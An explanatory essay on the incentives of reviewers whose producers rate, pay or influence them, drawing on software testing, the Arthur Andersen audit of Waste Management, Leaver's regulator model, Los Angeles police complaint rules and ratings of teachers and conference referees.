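# Reviewers graded by the people they review: incentives in quality assurance and audit

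## Who reviews, who is reviewed and who depends on the result

In quality assurance and audit, one party checks the work of another and reports to a third, who relies on the work but cannot check it. Accountants audit company accounts, inspectors visit factories, testers try software before a company sells it, and referees read papers for journals. In many cases the party under review has some influence over the reviewer's income, career or reputation, which can weaken the reviewer's incentive to report faults.

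A test manager who blogs as testsheepnz (2013) described an everyday version in which colleagues from the wider team, not just other testers, fill in a form rating a tester's competence in several areas. On most software projects the wider team includes developers, who write the code the tester tries to break. Suppose a tester spends the spring reporting faults in one developer's code and holds up a release over one of those faults, and in December that developer is asked to rate the tester.

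Kaner (2006), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Software Testers*, warned that programmers' ratings of testers easily turn into popularity contests and "foster gutlessness". He still wanted managers to ask programmers, provided they also asked people with other interests, such as technical support, and asked specific questions about the work. It is unclear how often developers rate testers. Kanij, Grundy and Merkel (2014), in *Performance Appraisal of Software Testers*, surveyed 18 project managers and found general staff appraisals, evaluations by the manager and forms designed for testers, but did not count developers' ratings.

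The developer here is the producer, the party whose work is under review, and the tester is the reviewer. The principal is the party the review is meant to benefit, which here is the company and ultimately the customers who will use the software. The developer's entry on the form is an upward rating, the producer's judgement of the reviewer's performance.

Some companies let developers test their own code. *Test Management*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Testing Foundations*, gives the usual reason for having someone else test it: people tend to be blind to their own errors.

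### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss is passing faulty work, and a false alarm is rejecting sound work or reporting it as faulty. Counting the misses requires knowing the true state of everything the reviewer passed, and counting the false alarms requires knowing the true state of everything it rejected. A principal who knew both could reward the producer directly, without hiring a reviewer. Reviewers are useful because principals lack this knowledge, but without it principals also have difficulty judging the reviewers.

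Some missed errors surface later. In the survey by Kanij and colleagues, the criteria managers named most often for judging testers included bugs that customers find after delivery, tied with the number of tests run in a given time. But a bug can reach customers for many reasons outside a tester's control, and errors can take years to come to light. Shareholders of Waste Management, an American refuse company, learned only in February 1998 that it had overstated its pre-tax earnings through 1996 by $1.43 billion, according to *Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the company's auditor.

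Principals who cannot wait for results measure something they can count now, often the number of faults reported. Kaner criticized this practice in a 1999 column for the magazine Software Testing & Quality Engineering. He had once assigned a gifted tester to look only for defects serious enough to stop a release. The tester reported as few as four bugs a month while eleven colleagues reported between 25 and 150 each, but the bugs he found helped delay an unready product by six months. Kaner argued that testers rewarded by bug count will report trivial bugs, near-duplicates and quibbles about design. Programmers then start to doubt every report. Some of the extra reports are false alarms, and others are true but not worth anyone's time.

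A review can be careless without missing an error, as when an auditor skips steps on accounts that happen to be sound. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, judged the opinions of American auditors to be highly accurate, although the chair of the audit regulator had called the 46 percent deficiency rate found in its inspections "unacceptably high". Any tally of accurate opinions probably overstates auditors' accuracy a little, because accounts count as sound until someone finds an error in them.

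### What a producer can hold over a reviewer

A producer may choose its reviewer, pay it, rate it, control its budget or its staff's promotions, grant or refuse it access, and later offer its staff jobs. Producers often hold several of these powers at once. Waste Management held most of them over its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The SEC described their relationship in findings that Andersen neither admitted nor denied when it settled. In 1991 Andersen picked a new lead partner for the audit, partly because his personal style suited the company's officers. Waste Management soon capped the audit fee at the previous year's level but allowed Andersen to earn more from "special work". From 1991 to 1997 Andersen billed the company's headquarters about $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other services, and a related consulting firm billed about $6 million more. Andersen took its billings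 into account when it set the lead partner's pay. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in Waste Management's history as a public company had previously worked as an Andersen auditor.

Within a single organisation, reviewers are not paid a fee by the people they review, and budget and promotion matter more. *Where You Fit*, a section of the textbook *Managing the Testing Process*, describes test managers who report to the development manager. The development manager is usually responsible for delivering a set of functions by a date, and few people will work against their own manager's interests. The development manager also divides money and equipment between building and testing. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, investigators criticised a similar dependence in NASA's safety organisation.

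The producer decides which records, rooms and people a reviewer can see, and often knows the date of the review weeks ahead. It is uncertain whether this notice matters much. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Unannounced visits led to only about 0.2 more reported violations than announced ones, against an average of 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

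The table compares five kinds of reviewer by how these powers are usually arranged, though national rules and journal practices vary. In the last row, the producer is a company that uses an AI model to check its own software or its other models.

| Reviewer | Producer chooses it | Producer pays it | Producer rates it | Producer controls budget or promotion | Producer grants access | Producer can offer later jobs |
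|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External auditor | In part; directors or owners usually have the formal say | Yes | Informally | Indirectly, through fees | Yes | Yes, within legal limits |
| Internal testing team | Sometimes | No; both have the same employer | Often, through appraisal forms | Yes, if the development manager runs both | Yes | Yes, by transfer |
| Hospital accreditor | Yes, where accreditors compete | Usually | Informally | Indirectly, through fees | In part | Possibly |
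| Journal referee | Some journals let authors suggest names | No | Rarely | No | Yes, to data and materials | Possibly, if the author learns the name |
| AI model as reviewer | Yes | It pays the running costs | Yes, if its staff's verdicts feed the model's training | It sets the computing budget | Yes | No |

The AI model has no career to protect, but the company has more power over it than Waste Management had over Andersen's staff, because the company can retrain or replace the model at will.

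### Four causes of a miss

When a fault gets through, the principal learns at most that it got through. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite a definition by the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo that helps to take the event apart. She defined audit quality in 1981 as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Write *d* for the chance that a reviewer discovers a fault and *r* for the chance that it reports a fault it has discovered. The share of faults it misses is then

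1 − *d* × *r*.

A reviewer who discovers 90 out of 100 faults and reports half of them leaves 55 unreported. So does a reviewer who discovers only 50 and reports 90% of them, and the principal cannot tell the two apart by their record. Lack of skill or effort lowers the discovery rate, *d*, while fear of the producer or a bargain with them lowers the reporting rate, *r*.

Skill is the easiest to check. An unskilled reviewer misses difficult faults no matter who made them, even with plenty of time and nobody to please. The principal can plant a known error and see whether the reviewer notices it. Training should also help. In the factory audits, Short and colleagues found that each additional training course taken by a team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more reported violations, so seven more courses corresponded to about one more violation.

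A reviewer that has the skill to find a fault but hasn't made the effort will find it once the principal pays for the hours, or once the reviewer expects a recheck (a second inspection of the same work by someone independent). Working papers can also show a lack of effort, for example if they list tests with no results or site visits too short for the measurements supposedly taken. A change of terms can separate skill from the other causes. In the Gujarat audit trial, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more truthfully under one set of terms than under another (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

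When fear is the cause, the reviewer has found the fault, and it appears in notes or a draft but not in the report. Such omissions also depend on the producer's power over the reviewer, so they should become rarer when someone else pays or rates the reviewer. The factory audits fit that pattern. Teams reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer paid, an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5. The statistical model compared each factory with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between factories. But factories may have paid for audits when they had put things in order, and the study had no rechecks to test this.

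A bargain also leaves the fault in the files, but the reviewer receives a side payment, which is money, a favour or anything else of value that passes between producer and reviewer without the principal's knowledge. Unlike fear, which can influence a reviewer even if the producer says nothing, a bargain requires an understanding between the two. An investigator would therefore look for a payment, a promise or a document, and for a reviewer who is lenient with one producer and strict with the rest. Ending the producer's ratings would reassure a frightened reviewer but do little about a bribed one. Sending a different reviewer without notice would disrupt the bargain.

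By February 1994, Andersen's team auditing Waste Management had quantified misstatements of $128 million, enough to cut net income before special items by 12 percent if the company had recorded them. The team had drafted the correcting entries, but the company refused to make them. Andersen's partners discussed the matter and approved the accounts anyway. The team had the skill to find these errors and had made the effort.

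It is harder to tell whether Andersen acted out of fear or struck a bargain. Andersen had a good deal to lose, given its fees and the partner's pay. But the lead partner and the company's two senior finance officers also signed a document, the "Summary of Action Steps", that let the company write off the accumulated errors over typically five to seven years. The lead partner told the board's audit committee about the uncorrected errors and a "plan" to reduce them, but did not hand over the document. In its complaint against the company's officers, *Dean L. Buntrock, Phillip B. Rooney, James E. Koenig, Thomas C. Hau*, the SEC went further and alleged a secret agreement with write-offs over as long as ten years. Both accounts describe a bargain, and Andersen's fear of losing what it called a "crown jewel" client may well explain why it agreed to one.

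The causes also overlap. A reviewer who expects trouble from a finding may decide not to look, leaving files as empty as if the reviewer had been lazy. In the factory audits, teams with a member who had visited the same factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations. Short and colleagues offer several explanations, which the violation count can't distinguish: returning auditors look where they looked last time, they adopt management's point of view, and occasionally familiarity makes them easier to bribe.

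### What agency theory assumes about motives

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies what happens when one party, the principal, hands a task to another whose actions or knowledge it cannot fully observe. In its standard models, everyone wants more income and less effort and foresees how the others will respond. The principal's main tool is a contract that ties pay to what all sides can observe. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, added a reviewer, called the supervisor, between the principal and the producer. The supervisor cares only about income, and the model treats the effort of inspecting as fixed. In one of his examples, a worker in a workshop makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner pays the engineer the same wage whatever the report, and the worker has nothing to offer the engineer, the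 engineer gains nothing by lying and the owner learns what the engineer knows.

The engineer reports honestly because he is indifferent to what he reports. If the worker can secretly give him anything of value, he has a reason to understate the faults and no preference that offsets it. The worker's rating of the engineer need not be secret, since the principal often designs the form. But it also ends the engineer's indifference, because his income now depends on the worker's opinion of him.

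Many reviewers would not recognise themselves in this engineer. Kaner says the simple two-party version of the theory, in which an employer faces an employee who wants the most money for the least work, is "insulting" as a description of professional work. He contrasts it with a model by Robert Austin, a writer on performance measurement, in which the employee also cares whether the customer is satisfied. She does useful work without supervision until the satisfaction is no longer worth the effort. In this model, measurement that rewards the wrong thing can lead her to do less useful work than she would have done unsupervised, which the simpler model rules out. By that reasoning, a conscientious tester with an upward rating might report fewer faults than the same tester with no appraisal.

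Some practitioners doubt that testers need to be separate from developers at all. CMCrossroads' *Independent Testers?* reports that teams in which everyone took responsibility for quality delivered far better software than teams that used testers as gatekeepers. This is one person's experience, without measurements, but it counts against treating every manager shared by testers and developers as a threat.

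Some patterns in the factory audits are hard to explain by income alone. For instance, all-female teams reported 6 percent more violations than all-male teams. But who paid also made a difference in the same data. At Waste Management, Andersen's staff kept documenting the errors as their professional standards required, and the partners still signed. Agency theory's prediction can still hold when reviewers take considerable pride in their work, as long as some of them yield when an honest report would hurt them more.

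## Why complaints push reviewers towards passing faulty work

Many principals supervise their reviewers by waiting for complaints. This takes little effort, since nobody has to repeat the review, and it works well if people complain about every kind of mistake. Producers usually complain about only one kind, the rejection of sound work. A developer will probably object when a tester rejects sound code, perhaps to the tester's manager. But if the tester passes faulty code, the developer may not know about the fault and has little reason to mention it, and the customers who run into it later have probably never heard of the tester. A manager who counts complaints will therefore hear about false alarms but rarely about misses. Some of the complaints will also be about correct rejections, because a delayed release is a nuisance even when the code is faulty.

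### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a miss costs the principal 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a correct decision costs nothing. The reviewer has examined a piece of work and thinks it is faulty with probability *p*. Passing it costs the principal 10*p* on average, and rejecting it costs 1 − *p*. Rejecting is better when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

that is, when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Misses are so much more expensive than false alarms that the principal wants the reviewer to reject a good deal of work that is probably sound.

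Now suppose the reviewer bears the loss from an error only when someone traces it to her. Producers trace every false alarm to her, but the principal traces only 5 percent of misses. Her average loss from passing faulty work is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so she rejects work only when 0.5*p* > 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the work is faulty. Her threshold is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. If a piece of work has an even chance of being faulty, she passes it, and the principal's average loss is 5 instead of the 0.5 it would have been if she had rejected it.

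Producers may also argue, appeal or turn unfriendly after every rejection, whether or not it was correct. Suppose this adds a further penalty of 0.5 to each rejection. The reviewer now rejects only when 0.5*p* > 1.5 − *p*, which requires a probability above 100 percent, so she passes everything, even though she is as skilled as before and nobody has bribed her.

A conscientious reviewer would do somewhat better. If passing a fault bothers her as much as a penalty of 1 would, whether or not anyone finds out, her threshold falls from 100 to 60 percent, still far above 9 percent. The principal could also raise the penalty for each traced miss to 200, which would bring the average penalty per miss back to 10. But few employers can do anything worse to a reviewer than dismiss her, and dismissal may not be a large enough penalty when they trace only one miss in twenty.

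### How organisations protect themselves from complaints

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2003) studies this problem among public officials who decide what people may have. Prendergast observes that organisations tend to use officials where they cannot trust consumers to choose for themselves. Someone may want a disability benefit, for instance, whether or not they qualify. Yet the organisation relies heavily on consumers' complaints to supervise its officials, and applicants who receive money by mistake do not complain. Officials can avoid complaints by giving people what they ask for.

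Prendergast predicts that an organisation with this problem will do four things:

- It will ignore some legitimate complaints. Officials then have less to fear from saying no, although some people whom they wrongly refused get no redress.
- It will monitor more in situations that do not need it, which might include auditing payments that nobody has disputed.
- It will take too long over decisions.
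- It will bias its oversight against consumers, so that whoever investigates a complaint leans towards the official.

All four look like bad management to a consumer with a real grievance. In Prendergast's model they are the best the organisation can do, because otherwise officials would give in to consumers. He adds that organisations use bureaucracies only where they cannot trust consumers, so the bureaucracies we observe are always inefficient. Testing departments are probably similar. Companies are most likely to set one up where they don't trust developers to judge their own code, which is also where they are least able to trust developers' complaints about testers.

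*Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (Prendergast, 2001) describes problems with both internal and external overseers. Internal overseers tend to be biased against consumers, while external ones can make officials so worried about an investigation that they change how they work to avoid one.

### Leaver's model of "minimal squawk"

Prendergast's officials want to avoid complaints. Clare Leaver, an economist at Oxford, asked why a public-spirited official would care so much about complaints, and why some would care more than others. She took the phrase "minimal squawk" from George Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify the firms they regulate in the hope of a job in the industry. Laws have since made it harder to move into such jobs. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) replaces that motive with a wider concern for reputation. The details below come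 from her 2007 working paper of the same title.

Her model has three players: a regulator (the reviewer), a firm (the producer) and an evaluator, who represents the regulator's professional peers or future employers. The regulator must be either tough or generous towards the firm. The firm's costs are low or high with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm should get a tough decision, such as a price cut, so being generous to it is a miss. Being tough on a high-cost firm is a false alarm.

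The regulator receives an indication of the firm's costs that is right more often than not. Able regulators receive more accurate indications than weaker ones. Each regulator knows which type she is, but the firm and the evaluator know only that the two types are equally common. She gains satisfaction *W* from a correct decision. She also cares, with weight δ, about her reputation, which is the probability the evaluator assigns to her being able.

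Events take place in this order:

1. The firm publicly announces when it will reveal its true costs.
2. The regulator, who knows the announcement and has seen her own indication, makes her decision.
3. The firm reveals its costs or stays silent, as it announced.
4. The evaluator forms an opinion of the regulator.

The firm never prefers toughness, so when regulators care enough about reputation, it threatens to publicise only the tough decisions that were mistaken. If the firm stays silent after a tough decision, the evaluator can infer that the decision was right. The evaluator learns nothing from silence after a generous decision, because the firm would have stayed silent whether the decision was right or wrong.

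Suppose, using made-up figures, that able regulators receive a correct indication 90 percent of the time and weaker ones 60 percent, and that all of them act on what they see. The evaluator then puts the chance that a regulator is able at 60 percent if her tough decision was right, 20 percent if it was wrong and 50 percent if she was generous. An able regulator who sees signs of low costs can expect an average reputation of 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 percent from being tough. This is more than the 50 percent she would get from being generous, so the firm's threat does not deter her. A weaker regulator can expect only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 percent from being tough, so she protects her reputation by being generous.

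Generosity also lowers the weaker regulator's chance of a correct decision from 60 to 40 percent. She gives up 0.2*W* to gain 0.06δ, so she begins to go easy on the firm when δ is more than about 3.3 times *W*. She won't do so every time, because if weaker regulators were always generous, the evaluator would conclude that any tough regulator was able, and a weaker one could then improve her reputation by being tough. In equilibrium she is sometimes generous and sometimes tough, and she is generous more often the more she cares about reputation.

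With these accuracies the bias is modest. However much the weaker regulator cares about her reputation, she is lenient in at most about 13 percent of the cases where costs look low to her. A wider gap in ability makes the bias worse, and with accuracies of 99 and 51 percent the limit is about 43 percent. The model gives a convincing reason for errors to favour the producer, but it does not by itself imply that the bias is large.

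The firm in this model can hide its costs but cannot lie about them, so every complaint is true. A principal therefore could not remove the bias by weeding out false complaints. Leaver also worked out that if the firm revealed nothing, or revealed every mistake, both types of regulator would follow their indications. With full disclosure, no decision would keep a weaker regulator's mistakes hidden. If the firm publicised only the mistakes in generous decisions, weaker regulators would become too tough.

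### A test on American utility commissions

US state public utility commissions decide how much electricity companies may earn. When a company's costs fall, the commission can open a rate review to bring prices down, or do nothing. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and Leaver used the length of the term to test her theory. Commissioners on short terms are closer to their next jobs, so they should care more about their reputations and open fewer reviews, especially when costs are falling.

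The rival explanation is capture, in which companies buy leniency with bribes or favours. These arrangements need time and trust, so capture should be easier when terms are long. Leaver adapted her model to include bribes and showed that longer terms would then lead to fewer reviews, the opposite of what the squawk model predicts.

She followed 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. In five states that changed their commissioners' terms, the average term fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years. The share of companies facing a new review in those states fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990, compared with a fall from 57 to 25 percent in states that kept long terms. The extra fall of 26 percentage points has a standard error of about 15 points, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

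Leaver's regressions, which adjust for many differences between companies and states, are more persuasive. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a 6.3 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of a review. The increase was 12.4 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the squawk model predicts. None of her estimates showed the fall in reviews that capture would imply.

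The records did not consistently show who had requested a review, and companies often request one themselves when they want to raise prices. If such requests explained the result, longer terms should have led to higher bills. Leaver found that bills were about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each extra year of term. She estimated the saving at $20.50 a year for an average household, which is probably too high because she assumed that a household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which looks more like its total energy use. American households used closer to 9,000 or 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would make the saving $6 or $7.

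The working paper and the abstract of the published article both report that longer terms went with more reviews and lower bills. A later summary of the article, the Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, also repeats the percentages for states that shortened their terms and states that did not. The working paper's conclusion twice reverses the direction of the result, but this seems to be a slip, since its abstract, introduction and regressions all give the same direction.

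The pattern could also arise because commissioners on longer terms have more time to learn the job. To test this, Leaver compared reviews before and after term cuts in eleven states, including some from the 1970s. Reviews dropped by about 20 percentage points when terms became shorter and showed no clear trend afterwards. If lost experience were the cause, they should have declined gradually as experienced commissioners left. This is a good argument, but she acknowledged that the cleanest test would follow individual commissioners as their terms ran out, and she left that for later research.

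The Cicero Institute, an American think tank, disputes how much Leaver has ruled out. It points out that capture often works through influence and future jobs, without bribes, and that a regulated firm may be the evaluator whose opinion a commissioner cares about. A large company can also complain more loudly than a small one, and Leaver did not test whether commissioners treated the two differently. These objections are fair, because although her results count against a simple trade in bribes, she says they cannot exclude the possibility that companies could use bribes or threats and found threats cheaper.

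### The Los Angeles police

The utility study compares places with different terms of office. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) comes closer to testing the effect of complaints directly. The Los Angeles Police Department twice changed how it handled complaints, and the paper compares what officers did under each set of rules. Like a reviewer, a police officer decides whether to step in or let something pass. Suspects may complain if an officer stops them, but have no reason to if the officer drives by.

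The first change followed the Rampart scandal, in which members of an anti-gang squad committed crimes including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. From 1998 the department's internal affairs division investigated every complaint from the public. Recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department dismissed 60 officers for misconduct in 1998, compared with an earlier average of 13 a year.

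A complaint could hold back even an officer who had done nothing wrong, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open complaint. Investigations took 8.8 months on average in 1999. In a survey that year, 80 percent of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. Many thought gang members were coordinating complaints to damage the careers of effective officers.

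By late 2002 the backlog was so large that it threatened other reforms. The department let commanding officers set aside complaints they considered minor or frivolous, and did not publicise the change. It upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002 and 916 in the first half of 2006.

Arrests closely tracked changes in the rules. The number of arrests per reported crime fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 2002 and returned to its 1998 level by 2006. For more serious crimes, such as burglary and assault, it fell by 29 percent and then recovered about half of that drop. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, an independent panel that reviewed the department after Rampart repeatedly heard that officers without a radio call would often "smile and wave". Prendergast's title comes from the officers' own phrase for the same habit.

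The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices neighbouring areas, did not change its complaint rules. Its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4 percent after 1998. They also changed little at the nine sheriff's stations in areas surrounded by the city police's territory. Arrests inside the city by the highway patrol and the FBI did not follow the city police's pattern either. A change in crime across Los Angeles is unlikely to have affected only one police force.

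The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Prendergast's regression comparing city stations with the Sheriff's stations, arrests per serious crime fell by about 26 percent with all types of crime weighted equally, and by 12 percent with more weight on common crimes.

The scandal may also have discouraged officers. Prendergast doubts this because he dates the scandal to 1997 and 1998, while most of the fall in arrests came from 2000 onwards. But Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009), in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, date its climax to 1999, which fits the fall in arrests better. The recovery after 2002 is stronger evidence, since an administrative backlog caused the 2002 change and the public did not know about it. However, William Bratton became chief of police that autumn, and some of the recovery may be due to him.

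### What the looser rules cost

The drop in arrests was not necessarily a loss. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions after Rampart, so some of the arrests that officers stopped making were probably unjustified. Prendergast counts arrests but doesn't measure how many were justified.

Looser rules also harmed people. Use of force per serious crime rose by about 35 percent after the change in 2002, while the Sheriff's Department had no comparable rise until 2006. Officers stopped about 587,000 drivers and pedestrians in 2002 and an average of 875,000 a year from 2004 to 2006. Prendergast variously gives this increase as 60 or 70 percent, but his yearly counts imply about 49 percent.

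From 2007 to 2009 the department received 800 complaints of racial profiling and upheld none. It upheld more than 80 percent of complaints from within the department, such as those about avoidable car accidents. This looks much like two of the responses Prendergast predicted in 2003: ignoring legitimate complaints and biasing oversight against the people who make them.

Police Magazine's *Report Shows Gains by LAPD* (2009) described a Harvard study that found residents' opinion of the department had improved considerably after years of court-ordered reform. Bratton had requested the study and a foundation that supports the department had paid for it, so its reviewers had some of the same incentives as other reviewers chosen by the people they review.

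The most serious claim against the strict rules is that they led to more homicides. Killings in the city police's area rose by 49 percent from 1998 to 2002 and fell by about 30 percent over the next three years. In the Sheriff's area they stayed level and then rose slightly. Prendergast believes the complaint rules had an effect, because criminals can only respond to a change they notice, and the arrest rate fell most for homicide, from 1.08 arrests per killing to 0.67. But before 1998 homicides had been falling faster in the city than in the Sheriff's area, so the rise may partly reflect the end of an unusually steep decline. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

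Policing is also an imperfect comparison for quality review. Suspects complained mostly about how officers had behaved, including violence, which developers rarely face from testers. A patrol officer can avoid a decision by never approaching anyone, whereas a tester or referee usually has to give some verdict on the work they receive. In the earlier formula for misses, *d* × *r*, the officers mostly lowered *d*, their chance of discovering a fault, while Leaver's regulators lowered *r* by withholding a tough decision when they had seen signs that it was right. Testers could do either. A tester who expects an argument with a particular developer might stop running the difficult tests on that developer's code, and the bug reports would not show that the tests had been skipped.

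### When complaints help

Prendergast's model of the police includes a second group who might complain, the victims of crime. An officer chooses whether to approach a suspect and, if so, whether to use excessive force. Even an officer who intends to use no force runs some risk, because the encounter may get out of hand or an investigator may misjudge it. In slightly simplified notation, he prefers approaching the suspect lawfully to doing nothing when

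*b* + *v* ≥ *c* + *m* × *s*.

Here *b* is what the better chance of an arrest is worth to him, and *c* is the effort. He can expect a penalty *v* from victims if he does nothing, and a penalty *s* from suspects if force occurs or seems to have occurred. The chance of that happening when he intended no force is *m*.

Suppose *b* = 3, *c* = 2, *m* = 10 percent and victims don't complain. With *s* at 5, the right-hand side is 2.5, which is less than *b*, so the officer does his job. If stricter rules raise *s* to 20, the right-hand side rises to 4 and he drives on. He would do his job again if victims' complaints were worth at least 1 to him. Suspects' complaints are still useful because they deter officers from using force on purpose, but giving them more weight means victims' complaints need more weight too.

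In Los Angeles, victims' complaints had very little influence on the police. Only 9 of the 71 complaints of neglect of duty that the department upheld in the first quarter of 2005 were about a failure to investigate properly. Arrests for drug offences, which usually have no victim to complain, fell by 40 percent between 1998 and 2002, while other arrests fell by 34 percent. If fear of victims' complaints had kept officers making arrests, the gap should have been wider.

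The same condition applies to the reviewer in the worked example. Complaints from the people harmed by misses raise the share of misses that the principal can trace to her. The table shows how likely she must think a fault is before she rejects the work. The principal would reject it at 9 percent.

| Share of misses traced | No trouble over rejections | Trouble worth 0.5 over every rejection |
|---|---|---|
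| 5% | 67% | 100% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 17% | 25% |
| 100% | 9% | 14% |

Tracing more missed faults back to the reviewer helps a great deal, but she will still be too lenient as long as producers can punish her for correct rejections. She could instead become too strict if the principal heard only from customers who had found a fault. The reviewer would then lose nothing by rejecting everything, and developers would need a way to complain about her.

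Complaining requires knowing that something went wrong. Police make an arrest in only about 20 percent of serious crimes, so a burglary victim who sees no arrest can't tell whether the officer was lazy or unlucky. Customers who find a bug at least know that it exists, though they rarely know who tested the software. Kaner's advice to ask technical support staff as well as programmers about a tester therefore makes sense, because support staff hear from customers. Households that pay slightly too much for electricity may never notice, and Leaver doubts that such scattered groups will organise by themselves. She suggests subsidising forums for users and having independent auditors publicise regulators' good decisions as well as their mistakes.

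When people cannot tell that they have been harmed, someone else has to check on their behalf. Prendergast proposes checking a random sample of unsolved cases to see whether officers followed them up. For a testing team, the equivalent would be to recheck a sample of the code it had passed. He is more cautious about body cameras. They make suspects' complaints more credible but do little for victims' complaints, so in some departments they could lead officers to withdraw further.

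## What happens when the reviewed rate their reviewers

People complain about a reviewer only when they are annoyed enough to do so, but many organisations also routinely ask the people under review to score their reviewers. These scores make it easier to measure how much a strict verdict harms the reviewer. Almost every American university collects them. A teacher who marks essays is a reviewer, the student is the producer, and employers and graduate schools rely on the grade. Students rate the teacher when the course ends, and universities use those ratings in decisions about promotion and tenure.

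### Students rating teachers

Teachers who give high grades tend to get high ratings. Students may be rewarding generous grading, or good teachers may have students who learn more and earn better grades. To tell the two apart, researchers need grades to change while the teaching stays the same. Wellesley College, a small women's college, came close to these conditions in autumn 2004, when it told teachers of introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students to keep the average grade at or below 3.33, a B+. Most humanities and social science departments had to grade harder, while economics and most of the sciences already met the limit.

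Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments before and after the cap. Grades in the affected departments fell by about a sixth of a letter grade relative to the others. Straight As, which had made up 29 percent of their grades, fell by 14 percentage points. The researchers also compared students' ratings of teachers in 5,378 courses, on a scale from 1 ("do not recommend") to 4 ("strongly recommend"). Ratings in the affected departments fell by 0.11 points (standard error 0.03), against an average of 3.41 before the cap. The share of students who would not recommend their teacher rose from about 5 to just over 7 percent.

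The 0.11-point drop in ratings is small, and because it affected whole departments, a teacher did not fall behind her colleagues. A teacher who marked harder on her own would stand out. If ratings fall in proportion to grades, marking a third of a letter grade lower would lower her rating by about 0.2 points. Students can also take other courses. Enrolment in the affected courses fell by nearly a fifth relative to other departments, and the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by about 30 percent.

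Butcher and colleagues found no shift in the entrance test scores of the students who enrolled, which makes it less likely that a change in who took the courses, rather than the grades, explains the lower ratings. Wellesley students could see their final grades promptly only if they had submitted an evaluation, so most of them probably rated their teachers before they knew their grades. This evidently did not protect the teachers, presumably because students had seen their marks during the term and knew about the cap.

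The Wellesley data don't show whether the ratings measured good teaching. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied this question at the US Air Force Academy, using records of 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to teachers in compulsory courses. Everyone in introductory calculus took the same exams, and the teachers divided the marking by question, so a lenient teacher could do little to raise her own students' scores. The students then had to take further courses in mathematics and engineering. These conditions let the researchers measure each calculus teacher's effect on results in both calculus and the later courses.

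Teachers tended to get better ratings if their students did well in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) but worse ratings if their students did well later (−0.31). The teacher who ranked last for later results had the sixth-best ratings. All the teachers saw the exam in advance, and Carrell and West speculate that some may have taught to it while more experienced teachers taught the subject more broadly.

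The negative correlation deserves some caution. Estimates for individual teachers are noisy, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in teaching raised either set of results by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The correlation between the two kinds of teaching success was −0.68 when the researchers ranked the teachers, but only about −0.15 in their underlying statistical model, which could be due to chance. A 2011 study by Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, cited by Butcher and colleagues, gives some independent support for the finding on ratings. It also used random assignment, and students who rated their teachers more highly tended to do worse in later courses.

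Lenient marking cannot explain the calculus ratings, because the teachers had almost no control over their own students' marks. The students were rating what they had experienced so far, while the academy also cared about what they could do a year later. A software developer rating a tester is in a similar position if the faults the tester missed have yet to surface.

### Authors rating referees

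Students rate lectures and office hours as well as marking, but authors who rate a referee's report judge only the review. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked people involved in NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to rate its reviews on a seven-point scale. The 7,740 volunteers included authors, referees, the senior reviewers who oversee referees, and outsiders who had not handled the paper.

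Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended accepting their papers. The other groups of raters showed no strong trend of this kind. To check whether the favourable reviews were simply better, the researchers compared 418 pairs of reviews. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of one paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and people other than the authors had given them average ratings within one point of each other. Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average and, with ties counted as half, preferred it 82 percent of the time.

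Authors might have good grounds for some of this. They know their paper better than anyone, so they may spot a misunderstanding in a hostile review that outsiders find convincing. The matching could not rule this out because it relied on outsiders' opinions. But even if every rejecting review had been worse by the full point the matching allowed, about 0.4 points of the gap would remain. Authors also have less reason to look for misunderstandings in a review that praises them. Some bias therefore seems very likely, though 1.41 points may overstate it.

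The ratings had no consequences for the referees, and the authors gained nothing by marking them down. If a conference did reward referees for high ratings, a referee with five papers could expect to raise her average by about 0.28 points by recommending acceptance of one she would otherwise have rejected. She wouldn't need any contact with the author, or even to be aware that she was adjusting her standards.

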